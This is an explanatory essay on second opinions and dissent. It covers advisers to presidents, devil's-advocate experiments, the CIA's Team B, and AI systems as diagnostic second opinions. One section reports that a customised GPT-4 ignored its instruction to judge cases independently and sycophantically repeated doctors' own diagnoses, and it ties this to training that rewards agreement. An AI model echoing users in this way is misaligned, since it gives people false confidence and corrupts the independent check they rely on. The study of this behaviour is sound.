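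The sequence of events within each case is better evidence than a comparison between the cases. In 1962, Kennedy moved from one option to another while his advisers were developing and criticising both. In 1965, Johnson seems to have settled on escalation before the fullest debate, which therefore had little chance to change the result. In 1954, the advice, Eisenhower's own views, Congress and Britain all pushed in the same direction, and nobody can separate their effects.

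The Bay of Pigs provides the strongest evidence of a specific failure. The plan depended on a claim about Cuban resistance that the planners had evaluated themselves, while people elsewhere in the government had information that cast doubt on it. An outside review could well have exposed the mistake before the landing. But even if a reviewer had convinced Kennedy that there would be no uprising, he would still have had 1,500 armed exiles and no easy way to send them home.

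## Tests of multiple advocacy: Carter's advisers, nineteen crises and Team B

Political scientists have looked for better evidence on multiple advocacy than four famous decisions can provide. Some have examined in detail how well a single administration followed Alexander George's rules, and others have scored many crises on the same scale. Psychologists have also run experiments on dissent, changing one thing and holding the rest constant.

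### Brzezinski as broker and advocate

According to Moens's 1988 thesis, *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, Jimmy Carter's advisory system came close to multiple advocacy in his first two years as president. Moens breaks George's model down into tasks for each role and norms for the process, which can be checked against the record. Under the model, for example, Carter was supposed to hear his advisers freely debate several options in front of him. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was the custodian, so he was not supposed to give advice or carry out policy.

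Moens applied the model to four decisions.

| Issue | What Carter had to decide |
|---|---|
| Nuclear arms talks, early 1977 | Whether to propose "deep cuts" to the Soviet Union |
| War in the Horn of Africa, 1977–78 | How to respond to Soviet and Cuban support for Ethiopia against Somalia |
| China, 1978 | When and how to establish full diplomatic relations |
| Iran, 1978–79 | What to do as the Shah lost control of the country |

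During these decisions, Brzezinski changed from a broker into an advocate. Moens still found George's basic principles sound, but he disagreed with some of the rules. If the advisers mostly agree, the system doesn't produce several options, because nobody wants to argue for the others. Moens thought the custodian could then improve the debate by joining it, and that George had been too strict about keeping the custodian away from diplomacy and public speaking. In his view, the system broke down under Carter because the custodian disregarded the free flow of information and open participation by the other advisers.

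On this account, a custodian does more damage by hiding other people's opinions than by having his own. That seems right, but as George warned, a custodian with a favorite policy has a reason to neglect the alternatives. Moens relies on the president to prevent this by appointing advisers with a reasonable range of views and insisting that they bring all their debates to him. But a president can't easily tell that he is missing a debate if the custodian is the one who should have told him about it.

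Moens studied only one president and one custodian, and he called for more cases. Brzezinski's role also changed at the same time as the problems Carter faced. The Shah might have fallen whatever advice Carter received.

### Scoring nineteen crises

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, examined how presidents handled 19 crises between 1945 and 1975. Janis and a fellow psychologist, Leon Mann, had earlier proposed seven symptoms of bad decision-making:

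- The group considers too few options.
- It overlooks some of the goals at stake.
- It doesn't examine the risks of the option it prefers.
- It searches poorly for information.
- It interprets the information it has in a biased way.
- It doesn't reconsider options it rejected earlier.
- It doesn't plan properly for carrying out the decision or for setbacks.

The researchers looked for these symptoms in each crisis. Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected vital American interests and the level of international conflict. Crises with more symptoms tended to turn out worse on both measures.

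Outside experts rated the outcomes, which helps because researchers who had just counted seven symptoms might have judged the result more harshly. But knowing the outcome can also affect the count of symptoms. Participants in a success like to remember careful deliberation, and historians of a disaster look for mistakes, so accounts written afterwards could produce a correlation between process and outcome even if process made no difference. Some crises may also have been easier than others, making both careful decisions and good results more likely.

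Nineteen cases are also few enough that chance could strongly affect the results. A correlation would have to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant, and even a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.83.

In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, Welch (1989) re-examined the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of the 19 cases. He argued that Herek and colleagues had relied on sources that new evidence showed to be incomplete, and he questioned their criteria and conclusions. They defended their work the same year in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

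Rescoring one crisis would probably not remove a pattern across 19. But if the sources misled researchers about the best-documented case, they may well have misled them about the other 18. Welch was right to worry about the missile crisis in particular, because Robert Kennedy's memoir hid the trade that helped end it.

### Later studies of process and outcome

Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, repeated the test with 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993. They read case studies to score how each group was organised and how well it handled information, and 21 foreign policy experts rated the outcomes. Both the group's structure and its handling of information were significantly related to the outcomes for national interests and international conflict. The situation the group faced made very little difference to the outcomes or the handling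 of information.

This is evidence against the idea that good process and good results go together only because easy crises allow both. But the researchers could adjust only for the kinds of difficulty they had measured, and they scored the process from accounts written after the event. Studying more cases would reduce the role of chance but wouldn't fix that second problem. Coders could work only from documents written before anyone knew the outcome, much as a pathologist can read a slide without seeing the first diagnosis, although it would be hard to keep them from recognizing a crisis as famous as the one over Cuba.

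An earlier study, *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), examined the same 19 crises to find out what led to errors in handling information. It identified five conditions: closed-mindedness, pressure toward uniformity, a group's overestimation of itself, the lack of a tradition of impartial leadership, and the lack of a tradition of methodical procedures. A good custodian could help with the last two, so the finding fits George's model.

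It doesn't test the model directly, however. A president could avoid all seven of Janis and Mann's symptoms by working carefully with a few like-minded advisers. He could also assemble well-matched advocates and still ignore their advice. These studies show that careful decisions tend to turn out better, but they can't show that rival advocates are the best way to make them.

George returned to the question with Eric Stern 30 years after his original article, in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*. They concluded that practices associated with multiple advocacy had helped to improve decisions and uncover avoidable errors, but acknowledged that governments had applied the model unevenly, which made it difficult to evaluate. George had an obvious stake in this verdict. Uneven use also lets the model's supporters blame any bad decision on a failure to apply it properly.

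### Dissenters who mean it and dissenters who were asked

George doubted that a devil's advocate could replace someone who believed in the alternative. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested this in two experiments, which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In one experiment, groups of four people considered how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. They sat behind partitions and communicated only by computer, which let the researchers control every message. Each participant favored less than $150,000 and learned that two of the others also wanted a low award. In some groups the remaining person agreed. In others that person argued for a high award, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, with identical arguments in both cases.

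Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides and produced the most ideas of their own, while those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting the position they already held. A devil's advocate can therefore make people more certain of a plan she was meant to help them question.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) then tested whether it would help if the group knew what the devil's advocate really thought. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then suggested as many solutions as they could. The dissenter worked for the researchers and typed the same prepared comments every time.

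| Why the dissenter argued | What the group knew about her real view | Improvement in solutions |
|---|---|---|
| She chose to | She believed her argument | More solutions, and more creative ones |
| The experimenter asked her to | Nothing | None |
| The experimenter asked her to | She disagreed with her argument | None |
| The experimenter asked her to | She believed her argument | None |

The last row is the most surprising. The group knew this devil's advocate believed what she was arguing, and she used the same words as the sincere dissenter, but asking her to play the part was enough to remove the benefit. Nemeth suggests that people treat a role-player differently because they can't persuade her to change her position.

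This could be a problem for George's custodian, who is supposed to find an advocate for any option that has none. Even if he finds someone who believes in it, her colleagues may discount what she says because he asked her to speak. He might do better to give her a regular place in the discussion and let her raise the objection herself.

But the "sincere" dissenter was also reading from a script. Her effect depended on the group thinking she meant it, so the experiments can't show whether people who really disagree make better arguments. They also didn't show that the groups made better decisions, because neither task had a correct answer, and someone who considers both sides and thinks of more solutions can still choose a bad one.

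*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment that compared real disagreement with the use of a devil's advocate. The researchers asked 201 employees and managers which of several alternatives they preferred, then put them into groups of three. Some groups all favored the same alternative, while others had a majority and a minority. In half of the conditions, groups also had a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports their favorite, and real disagreement prevented this more effectively than a devil's advocate did. Confidence seemed to explain part of the difference, presumably because people become less sure of themselves when others disagree with them.

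Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues tested whether disagreement leads to better choices in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*. They asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates, one of whom was the correct choice. Each member had only part of the information, and a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling it. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever succeeded. Groups that started with a disagreement did better, even when no member had initially preferred the right candidate. So someone who is wrong can still help a group find the right answer by giving the others a reason to share what they know.

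Devil's advocates may be more useful in groups that already disagree. Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey had groups of three repeatedly decide how to divide money between two alternatives, to see whether they would keep backing a losing choice. Groups that had both mixed opinions and a devil's advocate were less inclined to do so.

These experiments support Moens's advice to start by appointing people who disagree. They are weaker evidence about how a White House works, because the participants' careers didn't depend on the answer, they had no president to please, and nobody could shut them out of later meetings.

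### The CIA lets its critics see the data

During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies regularly produced a joint National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. By 1975, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, believed these estimates understated the Soviet buildup. Its chairman proposed that President Ford authorise a "competitive analysis".

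William Colby, the CIA's director, refused. He doubted that a temporary group could produce a more thorough assessment than the agencies could, according to the encyclopedia article *Team B*. The board tried again in April 1976, and Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed. The fullest account of what followed is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978).

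Two of the three outside teams worked on technical questions. The third, now usually known as Team B, worked on Soviet objectives and had access to the same secret data as the government's analysts. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led its ten members, who included retired generals, a former ambassador to Moscow and Paul Wolfowitz, then at the government's arms control agency. Members of the advisory board helped select the teams, and Pipes also did some recruiting. Notes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) record that he hoped to bring in Paul Nitze, a former senior defense official, who later joined the advisory panel.

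Team B's report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that the analysts chosen for the team were "known to take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat". They were asked to decide whether someone could make a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious and threatening than the official estimates suggested, but not whether the estimates were already too gloomy. Required second opinions before surgery were one-sided in the same way.

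The two sides worked separately for most of the exercise and met for three formal confrontations. The technical discussions went well, and both sides were willing to learn from each other. The argument over Soviet objectives was much less productive. The agencies had sent fairly junior analysts to face famous and articulate opponents, which was the kind of mismatch George wanted a custodian to prevent.

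Team B also had only twelve weeks, which it admitted was not enough, and it spent much of that time criticising estimates from earlier years. The Senate committee thought this made Team B's contribution less valuable, because the board and Bush had agreed that Team B would produce alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate.

### What Team B got wrong

Several of Team B's claims have aged badly.

| What Team B wrote in 1976 | What is known now |
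|---|---|
| The Soviet Union would have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | It had about 235 that year |
| It might already have deployed submarine detectors that didn't rely on sound | No such system that could find American missile submarines across the open ocean has come to light |
| A "large and expanding" economy would let it give defense almost absolute priority | Economic growth slowed, and the CIA concluded in 1983 that weapons purchases had barely grown since 1976 |
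| Its leaders seemed to have concluded that they could fight and win a nuclear war | Former Soviet officials later said that the leadership did not believe this |

The claim about submarines shows how Team B reasoned. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on finding submarines without using sound, and American intelligence had seen no finished system. Team B found this absence "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviet navy might have deployed some systems already. This reasoning treats missing evidence as support for a threat, so hardly any finding could count against it. Team B recognised that its information was incomplete and called for a full review by scientists of "indisputable neutrality", a standard that should also have applied to the selection of Team B.

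*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) summarises interviews in which former officials described a military command that understood how devastating a nuclear war would be. They also described a 1968 Defense Ministry study that found the Soviet Union could not win one even by striking first. The officials had reasons to make themselves sound sensible in hindsight, but the 1968 study is harder to dismiss as a later excuse. Soviet commanders may still have prepared to fight a nuclear war as well as they could, and Team B probably mistook some of this preparation for confidence that they would win.

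Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat whom *Team B* quotes, concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong. That is too harsh on Team B's account of the 1960s, but it seems fair for most of the forecasts that can be checked. Others are harder to check because Team B often wrote that something was possible or that Soviet leaders "may well expect" it.

### What its defenders say it got right

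Team B's best argument was that earlier official estimates had been wrong. In the 1964 estimate, analysts saw no reason to believe that the Soviet Union wanted to match the number of American long-range missiles, but the Soviet Union then overtook the United States. Senator Malcolm Wallop complained that the estimates had been out of touch with the Soviet buildup for ten years in a row, while officials who disagreed could do so only in "little footnotes".

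Team B was also right that the agencies had underestimated Soviet military spending. A source who had seen the 1970 budget reported a figure twice the American estimate. But the agencies had already accepted this and raised their estimates, so Team B can't take credit for finding the mistake.

Team B's most lasting criticism was of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. For example, the estimates treated nuclear weapons mainly as a deterrent because American officials did. The CIA's internal comment, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, called the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic" but accepted that the agencies had put too little effort into understanding what motivated Soviet military policy. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints parts of the Team B report, argues that some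 of the same faults still affect American assessments of adversaries.

Team B could be right about mirror-imaging and still be wrong about what Soviet leaders thought. It had good reasons to doubt the agencies' picture of them as similar to Americans, but much weaker reasons for its own conclusion, which relied heavily on Soviet doctrine and history, that they were aggressive and confident.

### The same data, read by one kind of expert

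The shared data did little to settle the dispute over the Backfire bomber, because the weight analysts gave each fact depended on what they already believed about Soviet intentions. CIA analysts had recently estimated that the plane could fly out about 1,850 to 2,100 nautical miles and return without refueling, while most of the other agencies put this at about 2,800. Team B replied that the difference hardly mattered, because the plane could refuel in the air. It acknowledged that the Soviet Union had few tanker aircraft, that crews had practised refueling very little, and that the bombers' bases suited targets in Europe and China. It still thought the plane was probably meant to be able to attack the United States as well.

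Choosing members from one side of the debate therefore had a large effect. Suppose that experts' estimates of a threat follow a normal distribution centred on the truth. If a panel comes entirely from the most pessimistic fifth, its average estimate will be about 1.4 standard deviations too high. Adding more members from that fifth won't reduce the error, and neither will giving the panel all the data if its members interpret it as they did before.

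Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought the selection was reasonable because, if the official estimates had been too low for years, it made sense to ask people who had thought so all along. In the example, the pessimistic panel would be exactly right if experts as a whole were 1.4 standard deviations too low. Moynihan added that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used experts who had doubted the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles that American officials had feared in the late 1950s.

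His example actually shows the danger of choosing a team to correct the last mistake. By 1962 the missile gap had proved false, and the estimates were about to err in the other direction. A team of people who had doubted the gap might well have encouraged the agencies to underestimate the buildup of the 1960s even more. Team B may have arrived at a similar turning point, since it admitted that the estimates had become more realistic over the previous two years.

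The Senate committee concluded that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome, and it recommended that future panels represent a broad range of views. It did not try to judge whose estimates were correct. Wallop objected that nobody can assess the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is accurate. He was right, for the same reason that a change rate can't show whether a second opinion is good. But much of the evidence was still missing in 1978, and the committee could criticise a lopsided panel without knowing which estimates were correct.

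Senator Gary Hart made a more serious accusation, that the exercise was "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that the official process already included dissent and that the Defense Department had more people working on the 1976 estimate than the CIA did. The agencies were therefore trying to give Ford their best judgment rather than argue for a dovish view, while Team B was trying to make the strongest case for one side. Any compromise between an advocate and someone trying to be neutral will favor the advocate.

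Team B's own influence is hard to isolate. Press reports claimed that it had completely reversed the 1976 estimate, but the Senate committee found this incorrect. Still, details had leaked to newspapers by December, and Moynihan thought official Washington had moved strongly toward Team B's views within about a year. *Team B*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, explores whether the exercise contributed to the American military buildup of the 1980s. Soviet actions and American elections also pushed toward a buildup.

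Wallop wanted several competing teams, each making the best case it could from the evidence. Bush could have moved closer to this by adding, alongside Team B, a team of outsiders who thought the estimates exaggerated the threat, and giving it the same access to secret data. If both teams had concluded that the agencies misunderstood Soviet motives, Ford would have had a much better reason to believe it than Team B alone could give him.

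## AI systems as givers of second opinions

AI systems already do some of the work of a second adviser in medicine. Some read scans alongside radiologists, and others are language models that respond in text to written cases. Researchers have compared both kinds with doctors working alone, and these studies give some idea of how independent the systems are, what biases them, and whether they have access to the original evidence.

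### Breast screening with one radiologist instead of two

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over much of the second radiologist's work. In 2021 and 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

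The software, Transpara 1.7, gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If workload means the number of readings, only about one mammogram in eight still had two readers.

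| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening was due. The researchers decided beforehand that AI-supported reading would pass if its interval cancer rate was no more than 20% higher than with two radiologists. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported reading therefore passed, but the trial didn't show that it reduces interval cancers. ecancer nevertheless announced that AI-supported mammography "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening. About 82 women had interval cancers with AI-supported reading and 93 with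 two radiologists, based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is less impressive than it looks, because sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Even if the interval cancer rate hadn't changed, finding 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. The other extra cancers might have been found at a later screening, in which case finding them early may have helped, or they might never have caused harm. Most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which fits early detection but doesn't rule out overdiagnosis.

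The trial is still good evidence that software can replace most second readings without an obvious loss. It is much weaker evidence about independence, because the radiologists could see the software's marks. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did not show its radiologists the software's results and used the software as a separate third reader. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this was better than conventional reading. Human double reading isn't always independent either. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* notes that the second radiologist at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm can see the first one's decision.

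Transpara also tends to miss the cancers that radiologists miss. In the comparison of software versions, version 1.7 gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers detected at screening but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Not all interval cancers were reading errors, since some were probably too small to see at the time. The newer version 2.1 gave its highest score to 93.5% of screening-detected cancers and 44.5% of interval cancers. It is more accurate because it flags more of the cancers that radiologists already find, so it is no more useful for catching their mistakes.

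### Asking a language model before or after deciding

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters if the doctor or the AI system judges a case first. They gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases based on real patients. Twenty-seven consulted a customised version of OpenAI's GPT-4 from the start. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources, such as medical databases, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise those answers. In both groups, the system was meant to compare its analysis with the doctor's and point out where the two differed.

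Two doctors who didn't know the source of each answer graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctors who consulted the model after deciding | 82% |
| Doctors who consulted the model first | 85% |
| The model alone | 87% |

According to the trial's abstract, the model alone scored 90%, which is apparently the median. The model did not score significantly higher than the doctors who used it.

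Both ways of consulting the model seem to have helped. But the 75% comes from the initial answers of the same doctors who later scored 82%, so some of their improvement may have come from looking at the case again. For the final diagnosis and next steps, scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The overall difference between consulting the model first and second could easily be due to chance. For the final diagnosis and next steps alone, however, doctors who consulted the model first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). That seems to conflict with the usual advice to judge independently before hearing another opinion. But because the model was better at these cases than the doctors, being swayed by it would usually have helped them, while being swayed by a worse adviser would do harm.

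Access to a good adviser isn't enough by itself. Everett and colleagues describe an earlier trial with the same cases, in which doctors who could use ordinary GPT-4 did not improve significantly, although the model alone had a median score of 92%. Everett and colleagues credit their own better result to the customised system. That may be right, but the doctors in their trial also had more experience with generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

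### When the model repeats the doctor's answer

A language model earns no fee for an operation and has no colleague to protect. But it can be sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. Everett and colleagues note that other researchers have linked this to training that rewards the answers people prefer, since people often prefer agreement.

*From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the trial's preprint by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, quotes a prompt telling the customised GPT-4 to analyse the case independently "BEFORE making any consideration" of the doctor's answers. The researchers noticed from the transcripts that the model didn't seem to follow this instruction, so they compared 29 cases from each group.

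| What the model's answer included | Model saw the doctor's answers | Model did not |
|---|---|---|
| All three of the doctor's diagnoses | 48% | 3% |
| All of the doctor's next steps | 52% | 24% |

The model listed five possible diagnoses, so when it included all three of the doctor's, it had room for only two others. This check was small and unplanned, but 14 cases against one is a large difference, and it shows that the model's second opinion was not independent. It doesn't show that the model was flattering anyone, because a doctor's diagnosis is also evidence about the patient. It also doesn't show whether the model repeated wrong diagnoses as readily as right ones.

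The doctors may not have noticed that the model was repeating their own ideas. In the group that answered first, 97% said the model's recommendations had made them more confident in their list of diagnoses, and some of that confidence must have come from the repetition. If a model tends to agree with whoever is asking, a patient who wants a particular answer might get it without having to seek several opinions.

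GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the trial can't show whether newer models are as easily swayed.

Commercial incentives can also affect the evidence. Public bodies and a cancer charity funded MASAI, but technology companies fund studies of their own systems, much as hospitals evaluate their own second-opinion services.

### When the doctor follows the model

Doctors also follow models, even when the models are wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries to answer questions alone, then showed them an answer, with links to sources, from a system built on Meta's Llama-4 Scout. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

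Doctors were much more likely to give up a correct answer when the system's sources seemed to support its wrong one. When the system was wrong, doctors kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of its sources supported it, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The doctors rated the sources after seeing the system's answer, so some may have found a source convincing because the answer had already persuaded them. Even so, showing people the evidence behind advice doesn't guarantee that they will catch its mistakes.

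Training may not prevent doctors from being misled by AI errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in which doctors had received 20 hours of training in using AI. When a language model gave them incorrect recommendations, their accuracy still fell by 14 to 18 percentage points.

### Why mixed groups of doctors and models do better

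Doctors and AI models can't sway each other if neither sees the other's answer. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined separate answers from doctors and language models to 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform for doctors. The data included 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from doctors, and the researchers asked Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B, Mistral Large and GPT-4 for their own lists.

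A program then merged the lists, giving more weight to more accurate sources. Each diagnosis got one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on. One doctor combined with one model did better than either alone. Adding one of the two best models to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor.

Adding a doctor helped even the four models, out of five, that were more accurate than the average doctor, because doctors and models often made different mistakes. Suppose a model ranks a wrong diagnosis first and the right one second, while a doctor ranks the right one first and something else second. With equal weights, the right diagnosis earns 1.5 points and the model's wrong one earns 1. If the second adviser were another model with the same list as the first, the wrong diagnosis would win by 2 points to 1.

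When a doctor and a model were both wrong, they were less likely to choose the same wrong diagnosis than two models were. With tens of thousands of possible disorders, different kinds of adviser tend to give different wrong answers, so combining their answers tends to favour the correct diagnosis.

The doctors' and models' errors were still far from independent. A typical doctor listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of cases, but in only about 30% of the cases that the best model missed. These figures imply an error correlation of about 0.3, close to the 0.34 estimated earlier for pathologists reading thicker melanomas. A doctor is therefore a useful check on a model, but the two are not much more independent of each other than two doctors can be.

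The benefit in real clinics is probably smaller. The platform's editors choose cases partly for their teaching value, which may leave out the simplest ones, and Zöller and colleagues treat the improvement they found as an upper bound. They also merged the answers by formula and did not test whether doctors would use the combined list well. Results are less consistent when people and models work together. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2026 meta-analysis in which such teams did not reliably beat the better of the two working alone.

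Newer models have also replaced these five. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), for example, compares doctors with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3. In Zöller and colleagues' data, adding doctors helped the best model least, so doctors would probably add less to these newer models. Hospitals could check this on their own patients, but Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published how often its doctors and a language model are wrong on the same cases.

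### How often different models make the same mistake

Someone who wants several opinions could instead ask several models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one set, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, for people as well as models. More worryingly, the overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

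Newer models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of AI-written responses where the better response was known. Each model picked the better response 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the effective-number formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

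| Advisers | Task | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor and a language model | Listing possible diagnoses | about 0.3 |
| Two pathologists | Thicker melanomas | about 0.34 |
| 67 language models | Mathematics problems | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Judging pairs of responses | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | Forecasting | 0.77 |

The tasks differ too much for a strict ranking, and any two advisers will tend to fail together on hard cases. Forecasting allows a closer comparison, since *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

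The figure for mathematics comes from *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), which tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, so no vote among them could have produced the right answer to those problems. The rate predicted from how often each pair of models failed together was only 2.3%. Average correlations can therefore make a large panel look safer than it is. The 5.2% estimate is rough because it rests on just 17 problems, and the official answers to a few of them might have been wrong.

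Voting also discards many correct answers that individual models give. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, but the majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) similarly found that groups of three models rarely beat their best member on clinical questions. Zöller and colleagues had more success by merging lists of five diagnoses from all five models. The merged list was more likely than any single model's to include the right diagnosis, but no more likely than the best model's to put it first.

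A few good advisers who share some errors can outperform a more varied group of weak ones, as with the dermatopathologists and the general pathologists. Hossain and colleagues also tested five smaller models whose errors had a correlation of only 0.20. These were equivalent to 2.8 independent judges, twice as many as the three leading models, but their majority was right 70.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the leading three.

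### What the model gets to see

In MASAI, the software read the mammograms themselves. Most tests of language models give them much less raw evidence. Zöller and colleagues excluded every case with an image because some of the models couldn't process images. Editors had also checked that each written case contained enough information to reach the correct diagnosis. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the written cases already included the patient's history, examination and test results.

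The models and the doctors in these studies worked from the same written case summaries rather than the raw information. This made the comparison fair, but it didn't test whether a model could catch a misread scan or ask a question that the first doctor forgot to ask.

Another test came closer to ordinary practice by using the hospital charts of 76 emergency patients in Boston. According to M3 Global Research, OpenAI's o1-preview, which newer models have since replaced, outperformed doctors on the study's diagnostic tasks. A chart is better than a tidy summary, but it is still mostly a record of what other people noticed.

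Patients who consult a chatbot at home usually give it only their own account. *Почему ИИ не подскажет вам правильный диагноз, хотя знает больше врачей* (Hi-News.ru, 2026) describes a large Oxford study in which people who used chatbots to work out what was wrong did no better than people who didn't. The models had the medical knowledge, but the problem was how people communicated with them. A high score on written cases is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will advise a patient who leaves out the important symptom.

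A chatbot can try to fill such gaps by asking questions. In one study, 98 patients at a Boston clinic talked to a Google chatbot up to five days before an appointment, while doctors watched. In more than half of cases, its suggestions matched the diagnosis that doctors eventually confirmed, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the doctors never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds set beforehand, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Google's parent company funded the study. It had no comparison group, so it can't show whether a doctor asking the questions would have learned more.
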